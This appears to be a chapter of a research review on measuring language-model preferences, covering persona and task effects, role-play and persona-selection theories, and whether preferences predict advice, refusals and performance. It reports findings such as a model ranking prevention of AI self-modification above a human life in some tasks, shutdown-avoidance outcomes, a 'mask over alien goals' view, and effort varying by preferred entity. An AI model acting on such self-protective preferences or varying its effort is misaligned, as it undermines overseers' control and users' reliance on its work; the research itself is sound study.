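Swapping two options or rewording a question should not change a consistent chooser's preferences, but changing the persona or the task may reasonably change its answers. A model told to answer as Donald Trump ought to answer differently if it follows the instruction, and a choice made while writing a news article may call for a different answer from one made for a personal video. Averaging over such prompts can remove differences that the experimenter asked for.

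### A default, a list or an average

An experimenter can fix one default prompt and report only the preferences that appear under it. They can instead report separate preferences for each persona or task, or average over a population of personas or tasks, as long as they state what the population contains and how they weight it. The table gives the probability that each of two imaginary models chooses x over y.

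| Model | Bare question | News article | Video script | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% video scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Depends on the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

If the bare question is the default, the second model looks certain to choose x. Reporting each task separately shows that it reverses its choice in video scripts, while averaging the tasks equally makes it look the same as the first model. The last column gives video scripts 80 percent of the weight and the other two tasks 10 percent each, which might suit a company whose customers mostly write video scripts. With those weights, the second model prefers y. The convention makes no difference for the first model.

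Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by averaging answers across personas. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as each person, and recorded the share of votes for each option. They then trained a smaller Llama model to reproduce those shares by default.

The researchers took each citizen's age, occupation, income and state from the census but made everyone a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, so the assembly had no independents and party was unrelated to the rest of the profile. With only six votes per question, an evenly divided population produces a split of 5 to 1 or wider 22 percent of the time. Each question also went to its own six citizens, so a cycle in the answers to three questions might mean only that different people answered them.

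### A bare prompt is also a frame

Most of the experiments so far asked their questions with no persona and no surrounding task. In a post for software developers, Microsoft (2026) criticizes a popular test of this kind. Someone asks a chatbot the same question many times in an empty window, counts the answers, and announces that Claude, for example, prefers React, a toolkit for building web pages. Microsoft argues that such counts measure the effect of the empty window, and that the model doesn't prefer anything. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't follow from it. Some of a model's choices might depend on the context while others stay the same in every context, and a test in one context can't tell which are which.

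Chat models answer as a helpful assistant even when the experimenter specifies no persona, because developers train them to. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted utilities to its choices. They did this both without a persona and with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975 over 200 tasks.

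Mazeika and colleagues tested whether surrounding text matters by putting their usual question after a long exchange about fixing a software bug. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. But the exchange had nothing to do with the choice, so the model was still answering the bare question of which state of the world it would prefer.

### Five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made the choice part of the task. Five models chose between A and B, either in response to a bare question or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line before the question named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its letter. The five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6)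 made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

The first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has better vibes. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy, had more objective answers. The researchers asked about every pair of countries in both orders, 20 times each. For each model and question, they compared the choices made in each pair of tasks. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of these 300 comparisons.

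They also varied the wording and the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B, so its results allow a direct comparison.

| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant differences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

A test at this threshold reports a difference about 5 percent of the time even when only the random draw has changed. The temperature result is therefore what chance alone would produce, and 3 out of 30 is too few to distinguish from chance. The task clearly had an effect. However, these shares measure how often the tests found a difference, not how many choices changed, and a small shift can be significant if the model answers with little noise.

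That may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, had the largest number of significant differences (33 of 60) and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest (15 of 60). Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context rises with capability, but less noise in a model's answers would also make small shifts easier to detect. Claude had 14 significant differences out of 20 on the two more objective questions and 19 out of 40 on the subjective ones, which is surprising if the task mainly affects matters of taste.

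An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini concluded that the model systematically favors the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues found that on subjective questions, the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries varied by an average of 1.9 places from one task to another. All five models ranked southern countries higher than usual in vlog scripts and northern countries higher than usual when asked the bare question. An audit that uses only the bare question will therefore tend to find more northern bias than one that covers all five tasks, though its result would still be correct for people who ask bare questions.

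A model's choices may also depend on who asks and how. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes substantial shifts of this kind in pairwise preferences. They add that the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about AI welfare.

### Stable and unstable readings of the same utilities

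The second experiment followed the design of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, nuclear war, and stopping the AI from being shut down. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each task. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings in two tasks | 0.96 |
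| Average change in an outcome's rank between two tasks | 2.5 places out of 50 |
| Rank changes between two tasks that were significant | 21.9% |
| Outcomes with a significant rank change between at least two of the five tasks | 60.8% |
| Largest exchange rate across the five tasks divided by the smallest (median) | 2.47 |

All five figures come from the same choices, but a reader can cite the first two rows as evidence that the preferences are stable or the last two as evidence that they are not.

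As with the held-out choices in *Utility Engineering*, the correlation is high largely because most of the outcomes differ a lot in value. If a model sorted the 50 outcomes into five tiers of ten and reshuffled every tier at random for each task, its rankings would still correlate at 0.96 on average. The outcomes would move by 3.3 places on average, which is more than they moved in the real models' rankings.

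The 60.8 percent is high partly because each outcome has ten chances to qualify, one for each pair of tasks. The test can also detect small changes because each outcome has 980 answers in each task. For any pair of tasks, about four fifths of the outcomes did not change rank significantly.

The exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" fixed at zero, so it is very sensitive to small changes in the lower utility when that utility is small. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 and outcome B has 0.2, which makes A worth ten times as much as B. If B's utility rises to 0.4, the exchange rate halves, but with all standard deviations equal to 1, the model would choose B over no change 61 percent of the time instead of 56. This probably explains some of the most extreme results, such as the 5 percent of outcome pairs in Mistral Small 4 whose exchange rates varied more than 155-fold.

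The exchange rate between human lives and money varied by a factor of about 1.9, and Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double depending on the context. This conclusion holds only if twice as much money has twice the utility. If utility is closer to logarithmic, as Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, the same change in the ratio could mean a far larger change in dollars. The models' exchange rates are therefore unstable, but a 2.47-fold difference in a ratio of utilities is not necessarily a 2.47-fold difference in amounts of money or numbers of lives.

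Some of the changes affect conclusions that people care about. For six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it wrote school essays. In vlog scripts it did so for two regions, and in the other three tasks it did so for none. A researcher who used only the bare question would have reported that Claude always puts a human life first, while one who used only school essays would have reported nearly the reverse.

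The bare question was also far from a midpoint between the tasks, since only the Reddit post's utilities differed more from those in the other tasks. Models answered it with formal, unusually hedged reasoning that was more like the school essays than the Reddit posts or vlogs.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. They used tasks instead of personas because a model can be given a task without being told to be someone else. That distinction is weakest for the vlog, where the model writes the script in the first person, as the user who will deliver it. A model may also choose what a typical Reddit user would say without being told to play one.

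### Personas with and without values of their own

Mazeika and colleagues began some prompts with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Trump at 0.13. One set of weights can therefore produce nearly unrelated rankings. The experimenter could average the Sanders and Trump rankings, but the average would describe neither politician and would change if a third persona were added.

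Lee, Lee and Cho (*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, 2024) seem to have found the opposite. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two questionnaires on moral and personal values. Each model answered as 200 random people, described by features such as age, occupation, religion and country. On average, about 60 percent of the answers to a question were the same, out of six options. The ranking of broad values also stayed much the same as without a persona, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98.

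Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the contrast. Naming a politician specifies which values the model should express, while "a married farm worker in Peru" leaves most of them open. Lee and colleagues also compared the default ranking with the combined answers of all 200 people, so individual departures from the default could cancel out. Their correlations show that the default prompt and the population average give similar rankings of values, which helps in choosing between those two conventions, but they don't show that each persona has the same ranking.

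For the same reason, it is not very surprising that three separate sets of 200 personas gave average answers that correlated above 0.99. Large samples from the same population will have similar averages, even if its members disagree with each other.

Individual answers were more stable for some values than for others. About 90 percent of the answers about harm and fairness fell on two neighboring options, compared with 62 to 68 percent for loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. In three models the researchers examined more closely, the persona's religion had a large effect on the importance of tradition. The average score was 2.48 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. The persona's sex made almost no difference to any of the scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training fixes some values more firmly than others. They also warn that the effect of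 religion may reflect a stereotype rather than what Orthodox Christians think.

### Playing a game and giving advice about it

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, compares personas with other changes to the prompt. It uses the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a selfish A offers nothing. The table gives the estimated offers of six open-weight models when they advised Player A, when the prompt addressed them as a player, and when it described the game from outside and told them to take the role of Player A.

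| Model | Adviser | Addressed as a player | In the role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Mistral models gave almost entirely selfish advice, but as Player A they shared the pot nearly equally. These results may be consistent, since a generous person might still advise a client to keep the money if the client asked how to come out ahead. The experimenter has to decide whether advising and playing are two frames for one choice or two different choices, and averaging them makes sense only in the first case.

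Cook and colleagues also gave the models 60 fictional American personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary with a competitive streak. The assigned persona explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6 percent in any other model's. Gemma became the most changeable of the models when given personas, even though it had offered nothing every time without one, and repeating that default prompt would have suggested an unusually firm preference.

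Disguising the game, which Cook and colleagues call masking, worked on most models. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount of any size and receives the full market price if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs are the same as Player A's, and in this version the offers moved towards zero. Cook and colleagues attribute the change partly to the models no longer recognizing a famous experiment. But masking also replaces a person with an institution. Someone who shares money with a stranger can refuse to give a bank a discount without being inconsistent, so the two versions may not offer the same options.

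Before masking the game, Cook and colleagues estimated that most of the models dislike unequal splits more than people do. Because the offers changed so readily, that estimate applies to the models under one description of the game and shouldn't be assumed to hold under others.

For finer control, the researchers changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in describing the model as "rationally optimizing" or as "fair and equitable", and took the difference, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model played the game moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards an equal split. Even Gemma 3 made fairer offers when the researchers subtracted a large enough multiple. They built the vector from prompts about the currency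 trade, but it also worked on the original game, so the two versions share some of the internal computation behind the choice.

### A preference direction shared across personas

Gilg and colleagues looked for such shared machinery across personas. They fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B made between tasks, which ranged from math problems to harmful requests. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that estimates a task's utility from the activations the model produces when it reads that task alone:

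estimated utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights the researchers fit to the data, b is a constant, and w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

Gilg and colleagues had trained this probe without a persona, so it might have learned only what the default assistant chooses. To test this, they gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's ranking should have predicted the evil persona's choices about equally badly. Instead, the probe's predictions from activations under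 the evil persona correlated with that persona's utilities at +0.243, which has the right sign but accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

They also used w as a control vector in Gemma, adding a multiple of it to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracting the same amount for the other. Under the assistant persona, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99 as the multiple went from strongly negative to strongly positive. Averaged over the six other personas, it rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95.

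The steering results show that the direction can control choices under very different personas, at least in Gemma, but what it represents is less clear. A reader of an earlier report on the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, suggested that the direction might encode what the model is likely to write about next rather than anything to do with value. The reply was that the probe reads each task separately, without offering the model a choice. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because each prompt still asks the model to do the task.

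The evil persona chose whichever task Gilg and colleagues had pushed in the positive direction, including helpful tasks it had been instructed to despise. This suggests that the direction does more than make the model more obedient to its persona. If obedience were the only effect, a positive push should always have led the evil persona to the more harmful task.

Personas can share a direction without sharing preferences. When the researchers gave Gemma completed answers to harmful and harmless requests, the probe scored the harmful ones 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the assistant persona and 1.15 points higher under the evil one. They also found no sign of a common ranking underlying the personas. The predictions leaned towards the persona that had supplied the training data, and no more towards the assistant than towards several others.

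It is also unclear how general the mechanism is. The same kind of steering had no comparable effect in Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in the prompt, the assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.05. However, probes did carry over to characters that other researchers had trained into a small Llama model. Whether personas share directions may therefore depend on the model's size, how it acquired the persona, or the persona itself.

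An experimenter can use one probe to get a rough estimate of a task's utility under several prompted personas, with one pass through the network for each task and persona. The estimates for each persona should still be kept separate, because averaging the assistant's with the evil persona's would cancel much of the information each gives about harmful tasks.

### Strong and weak preferences

Daniel Paleka, one of Gilg's co-authors, has proposed terms for this difference. Nottingham quotes him in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* as calling a preference strong if it persists across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing, and weak if it appears in the average over many trials but reverses under different conditions. He describes these as the ends of a spectrum.

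Strength in this sense is how well a preference persists across contexts, not how probable the choice is. The first model in the table of two imaginary models has a strong preference for x, although it picks y 30 percent of the time. The second has a weak one, although it is certain to pick x in two tasks out of three. An experimenter can measure the difference by splitting the variance of a choice as in the model-belief method, with contexts in place of the varying openings. If the contexts are weighted equally, both models have a total variance of 0.21. All of the first model's variance comes from the random draw, while 0.18 of the second's, or 86 percent, comes from the context. Experimenters should report this share with any population average, because more runs would reduce the uncertainty due to the draw but not the differences between contexts. A high share does not prove that the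 choice reverses, so they should also report whether the model picks y more often than x in any context.

In the earlier report on the Gemma probe, the model's default preferences were highly repeatable but easy to replace with a prompt. When the researchers repeated the whole measurement with different random seeds, the new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94. Under prompts that assigned a taste, such as hating cheese, the utilities correlated with the default ones at only 0.11.

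Whether a preference counts as strong depends on which changes to the persona or task are reasonable. Few people would call an assistant's preference for harmless tasks weak because it disappears when the assistant plays a villain. A school essay seems a fairer test, since users often ask for one and don't expect the request to change how the model values a human life. Calling a preference strong therefore requires stating a range of contexts, as reporting an average does. Widening the range can make a strong preference weak but can't make a weak one strong, as with the rule from the previous section that keeps only the preferences that hold in every frame.

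Nottingham concludes that utility functions are not a helpful way to think about language models, and prefers to describe models by their probabilities of moving from one state to the next. One reason given is that models answer at random even when everything about the prompt is fixed. This is a poor reason, because random utility models exist to describe such choices. Dependence on context is a better one. Researchers could still fit a separate utility function for each context, but this becomes unwieldy as contexts multiply, and the functions would not predict choices in untested contexts. Whether a single function is enough depends on the comparison. The correlation of 0.96 between writing tasks suggests that it would be enough for ranking nuclear war against a small debt, but Claude's choices about AI self-modification show that it would not be enough for closer comparisons.

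*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) measured five models' preferences between entities and tested whether those preferences affected behavior outside forced choices. The preferences carried over to advice about donations. Their effects on task performance were mixed, and they had no significant effect on tasks the models carried out as agents. Advice about donations is the closest of these to the original measurement because it is also a kind of choice. Doing a task well for one organization and badly for another would require a preference to influence effort, and a model could strongly prefer one organization without putting more effort into its tasks.

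## Whose preferences the data describe

Suppose an experimenter asks the same model the same forced-choice question in two separate sessions and gets x in one and y in the other. If each session is a separate agent, the two agents have different tastes and neither has contradicted itself. If one agent gave both answers, that agent is inconsistent, or at least noisy. An experimenter therefore can't call a model consistent without deciding, at least roughly, what the preferences belong to. In practice, experimenters often settle this by how they record the answers, before anyone has discussed it.

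The table lists five possible holders of the preferences. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before every conversation.

| Possible holder | Convention that fits | What counts as inconsistency | Two sessions that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | All questions in one session, with one answer each | A cycle or GARP violation within the session | Two agents |
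| The deployed system (weights, settings and system prompt) | Choice frequencies or token probabilities at the product's own settings | Choice probabilities that fail a transitivity test | One noisy agent |
| The assistant character | Answers pooled over ordinary wordings and tasks, with no other personas | A reversal that nothing in the character's situation explains | One character, portrayed unevenly |
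| The weights, as a source of many speakers | A separate record for each persona | A contradiction within one persona, but not between personas | Possibly two speakers |
| A set of rankings | Choice probabilities, fitted with a mixture | Probabilities that no mixture of rankings can produce | Possibly two rankings, each followed correctly |

The deployed system is the easiest answer to defend, because it is what a company buys and what its users deal with. Its choice probabilities are facts about it whether or not it has a mind. But on this view, any change of settings creates a new agent. The three-option model produces about three times as many cycles at temperature 1 as at 0.5, so it counts as two agents, one much more erratic than the other. Few people would say that changing the temperature changed what the model values. The set of rankings is the hardest answer to defend, because quite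 different sets can produce the same choice probabilities.

### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue against attributing preferences to the weights. A language model continues text, and if the text shows a helpful assistant talking to a user, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. They distinguish the simulator, which is the model and its sampling procedure, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have preferences, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". On this account, a preference experiment always measures a character, and there is no further fact about what the model itself would choose.

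Shanahan and colleagues compare the characters a chatbot plays to the object in a game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot usually doesn't, unless it has written the object down in hidden notes. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise never settles on one character, but keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far.

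Experimenters can test their view if they also assume that every character has a complete ranking and that the mix of characters stays the same from one question to the next. The choice probabilities then come from a mixture of rankings, so they must pass the mixture test. Most of the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected failed it. But a defender of role play can reply that the question is itself part of the conversation, so a question about cruelty may bring out different characters from a question about disloyalty. If the mix can change with every question, the theory fits any choice probabilities. Berger and Dung (2026) complain more broadly in *Mask or Mind?* that researchers hold many different role-play views and apply them inconsistently, and that it is unclear what each view predicts.

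Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They say it is unclear whether the metaphor of a simulator and its characters still applies after further training, which may make the two harder to tell apart. Most models in preference experiments have had that training.

### The assistant character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend the role-play view to trained chatbots. They propose that a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute preferences to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute preferences to a character in a novel. Doing so also helps with prediction. For example, if the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will probably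 also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

If they are right, it makes sense to ask questions without assigning a persona and to pool the answers across ordinary wordings. Disagreement between two sessions would then be like an author's uneven portrayal of a character across two chapters. Marks and colleagues explain some contradictions within a single answer this way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model predicts both that the Assistant will say no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and that it will be knowledgeable, and fails to reconcile the two. This is plausible, but an experimenter who explains cyclic choices this way needs to be able to distinguish a badly portrayed preference from no preference.

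The Assistant may also be too vague a character to have many preferences. According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, the major companies other than Anthropic have made essentially no effort to give it a consistent personality. They trained the model to be cheerful, helpful and inoffensive, and left it to infer what sort of person behaves like that. The results from the five writing tasks suggest that the character has settled preferences when the options differ greatly in value, but not when they are close.

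The Assistant also may not account for everything a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, holds that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might determine which character appears. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking, and the model learns to change character whenever a user seems bored. Answers pooled across the characters could then reveal a preference for whatever prolongs a conversation, even if none of the characters wants long conversations.

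*One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes a related position, the base model view, which holds that the being whose welfare matters exists at the level of the base model. It compares this view to a hypothesis, discussed by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that there is one lasting conscious subject behind all the characters. If such a subject had preferences and acted on them, they should leave some trace in every persona's choices. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common ranking underlying Gemma's personas and found no sign of one. Their result is evidence against a subject that influences the personas' choices, but it can't rule out one that never does.

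A coin-flip experiment suggests that the preferences may not belong only to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than write the Assistant's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. It also favored the outcome leading to the preferred task across 50 variants with other tasks and with heads and tails swapped. Its base model mostly gave probabilities of around 50 percent.

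Training the Assistant therefore changed what the model predicts when someone else is speaking. The preferences may have spread beyond the Assistant character, or the model may only be avoiding text that leads to harmful content, whoever is speaking. In the same post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when the researchers gave it the opening lines of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text. Repeating the coin flip with two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant prefers, would help distinguish between these explanations.

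### The conversation as the agent

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a thread, a series of processing steps tied to a single conversation, in which each step receives the record of the conversation so far. Congdon (2025) quotes the main parts of the argument in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers rules out the model because its weights are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them. He also rules out the hardware, since one computer serves many conversations at once and a conversation can move between computers. A company can even switch models partway through a conversation without the speaker seeming to vanish.

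Chalmers says that a thread has quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if an observer can interpret it, from its behavior, as wanting that thing, whether or not it has a mind. Quasi-desires are easy to have, as he admits, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has a quasi-desire to cover the floor. A system whose recorded choices fit a utility function would easily qualify, so his modest claim about threads is hard to dispute.

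Birch objects to treating a character in a conversation as a lasting mind. Keeling and Street (2026), who reject this argument, report in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that Birch thinks the user projects the character onto the text, because the processing is scattered and several models may contribute to one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* offers an online shopping cart as a counterexample. The cart runs on computers around the world, but it is still a real thing that a shopper can fill and empty.

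Hardware makes little difference to a preference experiment, since any computer running the same weights produces almost the same logits, but switching models could matter a good deal. Congdon notes that some versions of GPT-5 pass each message to one of several internal models. A conversation of 25 budget decisions could therefore contain choices from two sets of weights. A GARP violation would then show an inconsistency in the conversation as a whole, but it would not be evidence that either model is inconsistent.

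Opening a new session for every question is the cleanest experimental design, but on a strict thread view it tests a different agent each time, so a cycle of preferences across three sessions would not show that any one agent is inconsistent. Asking all the questions in one conversation tests one agent, but its earlier answers can shape the later ones. A compromise is to save a conversation at some point and ask each question in a separate continuation of the saved text. Every continuation starts with the same record, so each succeeds the same thread by Chalmers's definition, and none contains the others' answers. It is unclear whether the continuations still count as one agent, as in the old puzzle about a person who splits in two. But a cycle among them could not come from different histories or from copying earlier answers.

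Congdon's main objection is that a single instruction, such as telling the model to play a villain, can reverse a thread's quasi-beliefs. If so, attributing beliefs and desires adds little to saying that the model predicts text from its context. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behavior, and that a model will be too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there. The persona experiments give some support to both points. Rankings stay fairly stable when the writing task changes, but those of the simulated Sanders and Trump had almost nothing in common. Two threads that begin with different personas can be two different agents. An instruction in the middle of a conversation is harder to interpret, because the same thread continues while its preferences reverse.

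### Desires as part of the best explanation

Chalmers adds "quasi" to avoid claiming that these are real desires, but interpretationists think the qualification is unnecessary. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that having beliefs, desires and intentions amounts to behaving in ways that those attitudes would explain well. They emphasize that, on this view, having these attitudes does not require consciousness or intelligence, and that very simple creatures could have them.

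The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that desires exist if the best theory of a system's behavior includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them. They regard each conversation as a separate agent. Goldstein suspects that much of the talk about role play comes from a misguided search for a single set of desires for the whole model.

A critic can answer that geologists believe in plates because plates cause earthquakes. A desire inferred only from choices may not correspond to anything in the network that causes those choices. Goldstein and Lederman don't think that desires require structured representations inside the system, but evidence of an internal cause would still strengthen the case for attributing desires to a model. The steering results in Gemma are such evidence, although the same method had no comparable effect in Qwen.

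Several theories may also explain a model's choices equally well. The three-option model's probabilities fit one noisy scale, a mixture of six rankings and a mixture of four, and each suggests a different account of what the model wants. An interpretationist can reply that a theory has to explain all of a system's behavior, and that theories which predict the same answer labels may predict different behavior elsewhere. Evidence about the model's other behavior is therefore especially important. If a preference predicts only which label a model gives, a tendency to give that label explains the data as well as a desire does.

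### A utility function as a summary

Economists in Samuelson's tradition can avoid the dispute because they treat a utility function as a summary of choices. They have long tested households' purchases for consistency without asking which member has the household's utility function. Experimenters may likewise treat a conversation, a product or a pool of twenty personas as the consumer, provided they state which. If two sessions produce different choices, those are two observations, and inconsistency means that no utility function of the permitted kind fits the data.

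The economist Amartya Sen criticized this approach in several papers from 1973 onwards. In one of Sen's examples, a guest is offered a basket of fruit. If it holds one apple, the guest takes nothing, to avoid taking the last one, but if it holds two, the guest takes one. Adding a second apple reverses the choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks the rule about irrelevant alternatives even though the guest is not confused. Sen concluded that choices cannot contradict each other in the way that statements can, and that calling them inconsistent requires some idea of what the chooser is trying to do.

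Sen also pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing what they think is right over what they would prefer. Language models may also do something like this. Developers train chatbots on how an assistant should answer, so a model that refuses to rank two nationalities, or puts its own survival last, may be following a rule about answering. A person's choice can go against what the person would like, because the two are at least separate ideas. It is much less clear what a model would like apart from what it chooses, and a record of its choices cannot show this.

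Economists can handle the apple example by describing the options more finely, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. But with no limit on how finely they describe options, they can make any set of choices consistent. The dispute over the reworded life-saving questions in *Utility Engineering* was about the same problem. The experimenter needs a rule for which differences count, and it has to be based on some view of what the chooser could reasonably care about. The rule is easier to set in the portfolio experiment than in the apple example, because it is hard to see why an investor would care that a worse portfolio is also on the list.

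### From choices to advice and refusals

If a preference predicts other conduct, it is more than a summary of the original answers, and the kind of conduct it predicts might be evidence for one holder of the preference over another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute first measured what five unnamed frontier models preferred among 72 entities that could receive donations. The models made forced choices between all 2,556 pairs five times, with the order counterbalanced, at temperature 1 and with as little reasoning as the providers allowed. The researchers pooled the answers and converted them into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Elo ratings use the softmax rule on a different scale, so like fitted utilities they always form a ranking and can't reveal a cycle.

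Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly in a single answer. These rankings correlated with the Elo rankings at 0.91 to 0.92. When the researchers asked which of two entities a user should donate to, the advice correlated with the model's own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they asked each model to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The pairwise advice therefore matched the preferences at least as closely as the models' own direct rankings did. This suggests that asking a model for advice is nearly the same as asking for its preference. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own tastes.

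The refusals are better evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. In most of the study, the researchers started the models off with a statement of compliance, and they retried each question up to 100 times. For this part, they left the statement out and counted how many attempts each donation question took. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Refusals were most common when the model disliked both entities, a pattern an experimenter would miss by discarding refusals.

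The reasons for refusing also varied with preference. Three models called the donation a personal decision in 96 to 99 percent of their refusals about the most preferred quarter of the entities. For the least preferred quarter, they did so in 51 to 61 percent of refusals and appealed to neutrality much more often.

Preferences recorded in some conversations predicted advice and refusals in separate ones, so if each conversation is its own agent, the agents start out with very similar preferences. That similarity must come from something they share, such as the weights or the assistant character. The study can't distinguish between these two, because every session used both.

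### From choices to performance

The researchers also tested whether the models performed better for entities they preferred. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and said that a correct answer would help the user win money for a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 on the larger set of 9,427 questions. One model showed the opposite pattern, which was significant only on a smaller set, and two showed no relationship. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence.

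Even the model with a correlation of 0.64 showed only a tiny effect. Its accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for its least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers. The researchers could detect this trend because they asked so many questions about each entity.

On longer tasks that the models carried out as agents, the researchers compared only each model's five favorite and five least favorite entities. They ran each of 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks five times per entity, which gives 1,325 general runs and 400 cybersecurity runs for each group of five. No model showed a significant difference between the groups. If about half the runs succeed and the runs are independent, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points in the general tasks and 10 in the cybersecurity tasks. An effect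 as small as the one on reading questions would almost certainly go unnoticed. The null result therefore rules out only large differences in performance, and the researchers urge caution about it.

Other researchers ran a more sensitive test on seven recent models, using outcomes the models preferred as an incentive. They first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but even a prompt demanding the model's absolute best did not raise the scores. They then had the models write persuasive essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese to English, and the prompt did improve this work.

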